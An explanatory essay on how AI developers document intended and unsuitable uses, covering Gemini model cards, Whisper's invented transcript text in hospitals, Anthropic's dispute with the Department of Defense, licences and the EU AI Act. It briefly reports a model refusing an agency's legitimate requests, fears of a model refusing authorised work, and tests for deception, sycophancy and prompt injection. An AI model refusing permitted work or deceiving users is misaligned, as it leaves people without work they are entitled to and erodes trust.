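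A hospital that departs from a pump's instructions takes on some of the responsibility for the outcome. Gemini customers clearly depart from the instructions only if they break a prohibition. The clinic can say that shortening notes is a complex knowledge workflow, which is one of the uses Google lists for 3.8 Flash. Unless its terms of service say otherwise, Google may have taken on more responsibility by describing the intended use so broadly.

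Prohibitions are easier to enforce than warning labels. A toy manufacturer cannot make parents follow a label, but an acceptable use policy is part of a contract. A company that hosts its model can close the account of a customer who breaks the policy, though the company decides when to enforce it.

Google also seems to know more about the likely uses than it puts in these entries. One safety policy for Gemini 3 Pro aims to stop the model from giving "medical advice that runs contrary to scientific or medical consensus", so Google clearly expects people to ask medical questions. The results for 3.7 Flash include tests of complex legal work, understanding experts' documents, and biology research. Presumably Google chose those tests because it expected customers to care about the results, so readers can learn more about what the model is for from the tests than from the intended-use entry.

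### A card for robots

Google gives more useful limits for a model with a narrower purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, for example by locating objects and judging whether a task has succeeded. Google built the model on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its card refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for acceptable use but adds some restrictions.

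In its Gemini model cards, Google requires users to use discretion before they use the model in production, in a business or in public. It prohibits them from using the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport, or in other areas where a malfunction "could reasonably foreseeably lead to death, personal injury, or property damage".

This is much closer to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, because it is addressed to honest customers. It also doesn't require a complete list of uses, because customers have to consider for themselves what would happen if the model failed. A developer can tell them to do that before it knows who they are. Google could have written the same thing on the card for 3.5 Flash, whose mistakes can also injure people if a clinic relies on the model.

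Google may have had good reasons not to ban safety-critical uses of a general-purpose model. A robot can act on the model's output immediately, whereas a nurse may read a summary before anyone acts on it. A ban would also rule out a lot of helpful work in hospitals. Many hospitals would probably ignore it, just as staff ignore an alarm that goes off too often, and then its main effect would be to let Google blame them. Advice on how to check the model's work might do more good than a ban.

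The card is less helpful about the robot model's own faults. For known limitations, it refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card, which leads eventually to the 3 Pro card. A company building a warehouse robot would learn from that entry that the model may hallucinate or respond slowly, but not how often it misjudges a distance. The company would have to look for that in the separate test results and safety report that the card mentions.

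### Starting from the harm

The Gemini cards include a kind of hazard analysis, but it starts from harms instead of uses. Google chooses a few very serious dangers, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, and tests whether the model could contribute to them. When experts tried to get dangerous information about weapons out of Gemini 3.7 Flash, some of them obtained accurate and usable answers for every stage of both scenarios tested. These results set off an alert, but Google DeepMind judged that the model was below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get some of the details.

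This sort of testing is one form of care a developer can take before anyone has chosen a use. But it only works for dangers that are serious enough, and few enough, to study one at a time. Google does not test for an allergic reaction caused by a shortened note, and it could not test for every harm of that size. Wang and colleagues' objection applies too, because harm also depends on the people and organisations that use the model.

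OpenAI and Anthropic report this kind of testing in longer documents called system cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models from 2025. They found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, covering biological risks, cybersecurity, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed about the system as a whole, and included research on how the model works inside and an assessment of its welfare.

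Most of these topics concern problems a model could cause in any use. They are useful to a government worried about cyberattacks and to a large company with its own AI specialists. A small clinic would have to work out for itself what they mean for using the model on its patients' notes.

All three companies set out their rules for customers in usage policies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on how open they were about these policies. OpenAI scored 80%, Google and Anthropic 60% each, and the average was 44%. These figures are old, and a company can score high by clearly explaining a policy that permits nearly everything.

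Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship model, to 13 October 2026. In the same month, Google also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which is more than 90 pages long. The report covers training, safeguards that work while the model is running, monitoring after launch, action against customers' accounts, and special access for trusted customers, and then assesses the risks of misuse and of losing control of the model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers", which again includes almost everyone.

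### Evidence from other developers

Google's cards are not unusual. Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They recorded whether each card covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, its test scores and the computing power it needs, but only about 60% had anything on out-of-scope uses.

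Information about usage can be hard to find even when it exists, because developers put it under 97 different headings, compared with 52 for testing and 8 for licences. A hospital comparing ten models could not rely on finding it in the same section of each card.

A sample of 100 is small. Mamirov and colleagues justify their use of Hugging Face by citing Liang and colleagues, who analysed 32,000 model cards and treated the site as representative of AI documentation more broadly. But many of the site's cards are by small teams and individuals, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about the largest companies.

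Mamirov and colleagues also created a scoring system and applied it to 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. Software searched the web for documentation, and three language models judged how complete it was by majority vote. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the score, while out-of-scope uses make up 3%. A developer could therefore score 97% without saying what its model is unsuitable for. The score depends much more on whether developers report the kind of testing found in system cards than on whether they help customers choose a model.

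*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves, and what happens after release. Under this different scoring system, xAI, which did so well in the other study, shared last place with Midjourney on 14. IBM came first with 95. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36, and Anthropic met nearly every criterion that OpenAI met.

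The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This looks like a collapse in transparency, but the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. Wan and colleagues made three changes:

- They revised the criteria substantially, with new questions about how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor them.
- They scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI.
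- They researched six of the 13 companies themselves. In 2024, every company had submitted a report, and many had used it to publish things they had never disclosed before.

The new companies account for about half of the fall. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored around 30 each, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each, so leaving all four out would raise the 2025 average to about 49. Several companies scored in both years also did worse. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. The researchers had to investigate six companies themselves, including Mistral but not Meta, which may explain some of Mistral's fall.

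It is harder to say how much the new criteria contributed, because finding out would require scoring both years on the same questions. Some of the decline is certainly real, because companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs reported the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores. The 2025 average is a fair guide to how much these companies now disclose, but the 18-point fall probably exaggerates how much they have stopped disclosing.

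One finding that does not depend on comparing years is that how people use models after release, and with what effects, is among the subjects companies disclose least about, along with training data and computing power. So even when a developer hosts its own model and can study its uses, the public gets a vague description of the intended uses before release and learns very little about the actual uses afterwards.

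Companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM, disclosed much more than those that sell to consumers. Wan and colleagues think the scores largely reflect the effort each company makes. Another reason may be that business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, as Widder and Nafus recommend, while people who download a chatbot app cannot.

### Whether a list of prohibitions is enough

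Google could reply that a list of prohibitions is the honest way to describe a tool with open-ended uses. It cannot predict everything people will do with Gemini, and any list of intended uses would soon be out of date. A short list would arguably be worse, because Google could then blame every customer who went beyond it, while knowing that most would. A company that means to sell a model to everyone for almost any use should say so.

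This is a good reason for the broad intended-use entry, but a weak one for leaving out the unsuitable uses. Mitchell and colleagues' sample warnings are about conditions, such as the length of a text or the colour of a photograph. A developer can test a model under such conditions without knowing how anyone will use it.

Google already has information of this kind. One test measures how well a model finds particular items in a long text. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.8% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens but only 54.0% at a million tokens, the most the model can accept. The first figure is an average over different lengths, so the two are not exactly comparable. A clinic that pastes in a patient's entire medical history would want to know this. The card lists both figures in a table of test results but doesn't mention them in its intended-use or limitations entries.

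The 3.8 Flash card is similar. Google DeepMind reports that the model did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on an automated safety test in several languages. Google checked the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious, so the drop may not matter much. But a company with customers who speak many languages would have to notice the drop and decide for itself whether it matters.

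*Building Trust* (2024) suggests two additions to the model card format. The intended-use section would explain how to use a model, as well as who should use it and for what. A separate statement would list known problems that the developer does not intend to fix or cannot fix. The paper's example is a language model with no protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read.

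Such a statement would help the clinic. If the developer wrote that its model sometimes leaves details out of summaries and that it could not prevent this, the clinic would know to check whether a summary had left out allergies. The developer would also benefit, because it could later say it had warned the clinic. That seems fair when nobody knows how to fix the fault, but less fair when the developer could fix it and prefers not to. The proposal allows the same statement in both cases.

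Google's defence also becomes weaker with each release. Between December 2025 and September 2026 it published cards for at least five Flash models. It also runs the Gemini app and hosts the models for other companies, so it could add a paragraph to each new card about how people used the previous model and what went wrong. Some customers would want to keep their uses confidential, but Google could publish totals for each industry without naming anyone.

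## When deployers go past the developer's limits: Whisper and Claude

Google's Gemini model cards give honest customers little idea of what the models are unsuitable for. OpenAI and Anthropic have each been clearer about how a model should not be used, and in both cases other organisations wanted to use it in those ways anyway. Companies put OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, into hospitals although OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses. The US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop two limits on its language model, Claude, and moved to exclude the company from military work when it refused.

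### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI released Whisper, which turns recorded speech into text, as an open-weight model in 2022. In the model card, OpenAI disclosed that Whisper sometimes produces text that nobody spoke, and recommended against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors in a transcript could have serious consequences. The recommendation wasn't binding, because OpenAI released Whisper under the MIT licence, which lets people use software for any purpose and disclaims liability for the results.

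The company Nabla trained Whisper further on medical language and built it into a tool that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool. Doctors make decisions from notes, which weakens the argument Nabla could have made that writing notes is not the same as making decisions.

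Allison Koenecke and colleagues had published a study of text that Whisper invents earlier that year. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes many speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these inventions, or roughly four in every thousand transcripts, to be harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority.

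These figures do not measure how often a hospital's own notes contain inventions, because Koenecke and colleagues did not test Nabla's adapted version and their clips were not medical consultations. They also found more inventions in recordings with long pauses, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes, and people with aphasia pause more than most speakers. But hospitals also treat people who have aphasia after a stroke. A tool that makes more mistakes when someone struggles to speak is least reliable for these patients, who would also find it hardest to correct the record.

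Nabla relied on doctors to catch mistakes, since they had to edit and approve each note. This is a reasonable safeguard, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise most of the text Whisper invents when somebody is speaking. But Nabla's tool deleted the original recording, which the company said was for data safety. A doctor who doubted a sentence an hour later had no recording to check it against, and neither did anyone investigating a complaint.

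### What has changed since 2024

Large-v3, a later version of Whisper than the one in the study, still has the fault. In one test, it produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same version on a different set of non-speech sounds. Neither figure is comparable with Koenecke's 1%, because her clips contained speech. They are relevant to a clinic mainly because a microphone may keep running while a doctor examines someone in silence.

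Deployers now have better ways to deal with this. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran, which reduced their figure to 27.33% and made the model only slightly worse at transcribing real speech. The modified Whisper in *Calm-Whisper* invents text over 80% less often on clips without speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the phrases that Whisper invents most often, so that software can find and remove them.

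But each deployer has to apply such a fix itself, because OpenAI cannot replace the copies that people have already downloaded. Some developers have also trained other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults may spread to those models. However, one such model, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings, according to *Calm-Whisper*.

Switching to an unrelated model may not help much either. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several newer speech recognisers on noise, and they produced text for at least a quarter of the files. The researchers' own system did so for 4.5%, but they chose the noises, so it may do less well elsewhere.

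In 2025, England's National Health Service issued guidance under which a tool that summarises consultations is likely to count as a medical device. This makes sense because a medical note-taker has a stated purpose, even if the model inside it does not, so regulators can ask its maker for much of what they ask of a pump manufacturer.

### Who answered for Whisper's errors

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it appreciated the researchers' findings and was working to reduce the text Whisper invented. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was addressing it. Both companies answered in the limited sense that they gave explanations, but they gave them to a reporter and not to patients, and neither accepted liability in its reply.

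In practice, most of the responsibility fell on the doctors who approved the notes. That seems unfair unless someone had told them what to look for. A doctor who expects misheard words will check drug names, but may not suspect a fluent sentence about something nobody mentioned.

Nabla seems more responsible than OpenAI. It chose the medical use, could read the warning, adapted the model, and sold the result under its own name. Under ISO's rule about changing a device's intended use, a company that did this to a medical device would count as its manufacturer. Unlike OpenAI, Nabla was also in a position to test the tool on consultations.

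OpenAI's warning does not fully settle who is responsible. The company disclosed the fault and advised against high-risk uses, but chose a licence that permitted them. Once hospitals' use of Whisper was public knowledge, OpenAI could have added advice to the next version's model card for companies that would ignore the warning, such as keeping the recording until a doctor has checked the note.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

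Anthropic's limits on Claude were part of a contract, so the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to negotiate their removal. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

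Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for instance, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

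Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical for national defence, but he considered present AI systems too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

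Amodei's main objection to mass domestic surveillance was that it threatens civil liberties. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Anthropic also raised a concern about reliability, telling the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

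The department's main argument was about who should decide what the armed forces do. Hegseth said it should be the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. President Trump said the company wanted the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, gave a more practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to have one of its limits waived. A military would understandably not accept that. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic had never wanted a part in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

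Both sides had a point, but about different limits. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it is well placed to say that the model is too unreliable to choose targets. Pump manufacturers routinely set such limits. The department could still disagree about the evidence, since it and its contractors test each model before using it.

Anthropic has no such advantage in deciding how much surveillance a democracy should allow. A pump manufacturer might know which drugs its pump can deliver, but we wouldn't ask it to decide which patients deserve them. But the department is not neutral about limits on its own powers. Congress would normally settle this kind of question, and Amodei complained that it had not. Until it does, a company can reasonably decline to supply a product for a use it thinks is wrong, as long as the government is free to buy from someone else.

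The department's position resembles the argument that makers of general-purpose tools are not responsible for how people use them, but here the customer was making that argument. Anthropic was claiming more responsibility for its product than the department wanted it to have.

### How the government responded

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

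Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments like Defense had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation arrived on 4 March and was narrower, covering only work on national security systems. That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

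Hegseth had told Amodei that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. His January order requires suppliers that sign new contracts to accept any lawful use. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. That deal apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. He later apologised for its tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

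Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the department from using a rival's model. Thompson would not accept this as a reason to give in, but it means that a limit on what the military may do with AI has to come from the law or from all the leading developers at once.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, heard one case. The other went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which issued its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

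| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two judges to one |
| Was the government retaliating against Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The law is about covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. | The department could reasonably treat it as one. |

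Lin was not persuaded that the government feared sabotage. She cited Michael's friendly email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model. The department had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. The remaining reason was that officials did not trust Anthropic, mainly because it had criticised them in public. Lin held that this was not enough, and that the government had also denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

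Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also took seriously the possibility that a heavily restricted model could shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

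This fear has some basis, because nobody can read a model's weights, as both sides can read a written contract, to find out what the model will refuse. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant to obstruct the agency, but a similar refusal could matter a great deal in a war.

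Whether the fear justified singling out Anthropic is less clear, since every developer trains its models to refuse some things. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government can decline to buy a model it dislikes, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Thayer (2026), who supports the department, accepts part of this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses, but agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

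The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin blocked two wider measures, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. After her decision, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case. That case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

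The courts disagreed about what action the government may take against a company that insists on its limits. Neither held that a customer must accept a developer's limits, and Lin said the department was free to choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

### What a contract adds to a warning

OpenAI's warning did not require Nabla to ask for permission, so the two companies never had to discuss whether Whisper was good enough for medical notes. The contract led the department to ask Anthropic, and for three months Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses about what Claude could safely do. Reed and colleagues found that this kind of exchange between developer and deployer is often missing.

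But the contract gave Anthropic very little power to stop a customer that broke it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but the government's version ran on systems that Anthropic could not access. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the department's requests, alter the model or shut it down, and called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

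In this respect, the government's copy of Claude was more like a downloaded copy of Whisper than an ordinary chatbot. If the department had secretly used Claude for surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower. It could then have sued the department or refused to supply the next model.

Refusing also put Anthropic's revenue at risk. The company estimated that if the government's measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the measures. Anthropic could afford a long court case, but a start-up with one large government contract might have had to give in. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies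 to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

How well a contract works therefore depends on which party is stronger. At Norhashim's roundtable, participants worried about small customers who must accept whatever a developer offers. Here the customer was stronger and could punish the developer in ways no hospital could.

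### Licences that restrict use

A developer that releases a model openly can also write a licence that lets people use the model only if they avoid certain uses. BigScience's BLOOM language model, Meta's Llama models and the image generator Stable Diffusion all have such licences. An ordinary open-source licence allows any use, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of work.

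Some of these licences restrict uses in the areas in dispute here. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) list medical and legal uses among Stable Diffusion's restrictions and military uses among DeepSeek's. If OpenAI had restricted medical uses in Whisper's licence, Nabla would have had a strong reason to negotiate with OpenAI or choose another model.

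Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy that the card or licence mentioned. Permissive open-source licences covered 61.4% of the models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the total. Alibaba has a usage policy for the Qwen models but does not mention it in their cards or licences, so a company could download one and never learn that the policy exists.

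Chae and colleagues also found that 75.2% of the models had documentation on safety. This figure is probably too high, because they searched for keywords. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so documentation that merely promotes a model's capabilities could be counted as discussing those dangers. More popular models were no better documented than others, which suggests that customers are not putting much pressure on developers.

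Even a clear restriction may be hard to enforce, for several reasons:

- **Copyright may not apply.** Open-source licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights qualify, and Chae and colleagues think it unlikely.
- **The user may not have agreed.** Without copyright, the developer needs a contract. American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
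- **The documents may conflict.** If a permissive licence allows every use, a separate policy that forbids some of them may have no legal effect.
- **The developer may never find out.** It cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

Chae and colleagues propose three documents with separate purposes. A safety card would describe the model and its known faults, a standard use policy would list what people should not do with it, and a revised version of the Apache licence would include that policy and make it binding. The card would also name any other models whose output the developer used in training, so a hospital considering a speech recogniser could see that it was trained on Whisper's transcripts and test it for the same fault.

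They accept that lawsuits will be rare, so they suggest other ways to encourage compliance. Websites that host models could make people acknowledge the safety information before downloading, let users report misuse, and remove models that are repeatedly misused. Removal would do little about copies that people already have. The acknowledgement seems more useful, even though most people click through without reading. A company like Nabla could not later claim it was unaware of the warning, and a hospital or a court could ask what it had done in response.

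## How European Union law handles models without one purpose

A licence or a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and the weaker party may have little say in its terms. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives developers and deployers duties that mostly do not depend on their contracts. Legislators first designed the Act for AI systems with a definite use. They added rules for general-purpose models later, and the two parts don't fit together perfectly.

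The Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* defines a *provider* as an organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge.

### A law built on intended purpose

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, which include sorting CVs, marking exams and deciding who can get a loan. Most other AI systems are subject to few or no duties.

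An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is on a list in the Act. The classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The same ranking software could therefore be high-risk if its provider sells it for choosing job applicants, but not if it is sold for choosing songs.

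Much like a pump manufacturer, the provider of a high-risk system must analyse the risks of the system's intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, test the system, write instructions, and keep watching for problems after the sale.

A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme because its developer may have no particular use in mind. If only stated uses count, the developer can avoid the high-risk rules by stating none. Counting every possible use would require the developer to analyse hiring, exams, loans and everything else on the list before releasing anything. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk, and the Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

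The new chapter separates models from systems. A model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a screen where people type questions. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system that uses it. The high-risk rules apply to systems, while the new chapter gives the model's provider duties that apply regardless of how the model is used.

### Duties that come with the model

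Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk as defined in the Act.

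The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, lists four such risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google tests Gemini for much the same risks.

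The main strength of the approach is that a developer can do all this before anyone has chosen a use. But an allergy omitted from a patient's notes is not a systemic risk, however many clinics use the model, unless the harm is large enough to affect public health. Wang and colleagues' point that computing power is a weak indicator of harm also applies.

The Code also requires companies to decide who inside the organisation is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that they manage it properly. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles Thompson's proposal that organisations name people in advance to watch for defects.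 However, most of these overseers will be the company's own employees, who may be well informed but less independent than outsiders.

### Who counts as a model's provider

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the July 2025 version of the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, such a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

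Very few companies will reach that threshold. The threshold protects small firms from having to document a model they did not make, but it also lets a company change a model's behaviour considerably with a little extra training and have no obligations as a model provider, though it may still have many as the provider of a high-risk system. Even a company that passes the threshold has to document only its own modification, under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025).

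### The documentation form

The Code includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which providers can use to record details such as the model's size, design, training data and energy use. Crosses beside each entry show who should receive the information. Companies that build on the model get their part without having to ask. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, gets its part only on request, and national authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office.

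In the entry on intended uses, the provider can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits, in about 200 words. A provider that describes only restricted or prohibited uses never has to state what its model is for. If it describes intended uses instead, it can follow the form's own examples, which range from translation and scheduling to a "variety of natural language tasks", a phrase that would cover most of what people do with a chatbot.

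A provider that lists restrictions cannot list only uses that EU or international law already prohibits. This condition is useful, but the entry does not require a provider to warn an honest customer that the model is unsuitable for a job.

A provider can also enter "N/A" if describing either kind of use is incompatible with its licence. A developer whose licence allows any purpose, as Whisper's does, could probably do so. But OpenAI still advised against high-risk uses of Whisper, so customers could learn less from a form with "N/A" in this entry than from OpenAI's voluntary model card.

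In another entry, which comes closer to what customers need, the provider describes the types of system people can build the model into, or the types they should not. The examples include decision support and surveillance. A provider could use this entry to warn customers against building its model into anything that ranks people, but it could also write only that the model suits conversational assistants.

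The form has no entry for known faults. A company that builds on the model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and providers that have signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days. This addresses the problem Reed and colleagues describe, in which knowledge of risks stays with the company that has it. But the company building on the model has to know what to ask, and the commitment does not cover an employer or a clinic that only uses the finished product. The public may see none of this information, because the Code only encourages providers to consider publishing what they document. A model card, by contrast, is voluntary but public.

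### When a general chatbot becomes high-risk

A vague description of a finished AI system can lead to its classification as high-risk. In 2026 the European Commission consulted the public on how to classify systems with many purposes. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

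A company cannot avoid this just by adding a sentence to its terms of service. If the terms rule out using its chatbot for hiring but its advertisements show a recruiter ranking applicants with it, the exclusion does not count. The law firm Freshfields reaches the same conclusion and advises that providers must describe the intended use in all relevant materials.

This would close the most obvious loophole in a law based on intended purpose. If Google described a chatbot as broadly as it describes Gemini in its recent model cards, as suitable for "users, developers, and enterprises" with business workflows, the chatbot might count as a high-risk system. The prohibitions in those cards would not clearly prevent this, because none mentions hiring, exams or loans.

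The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The draft would also give companies a strong reason to exclude every high-risk use in every document, including uses where the chatbot might do some good.

### Becoming a provider by changing the purpose

Article 25 of the Act deals with companies further along the chain. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

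- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can leave the duties with someone else.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes the system high-risk.

The last case resembles ISO's rule about changing a medical device's intended use. The duties begin only when someone chooses a use, and they fall on whoever chose it. This is a sensible way to deal with unknown uses, because nobody has to foresee them.

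The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider. An amendment of July 2026 specifies that the original provider must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing where relevant.

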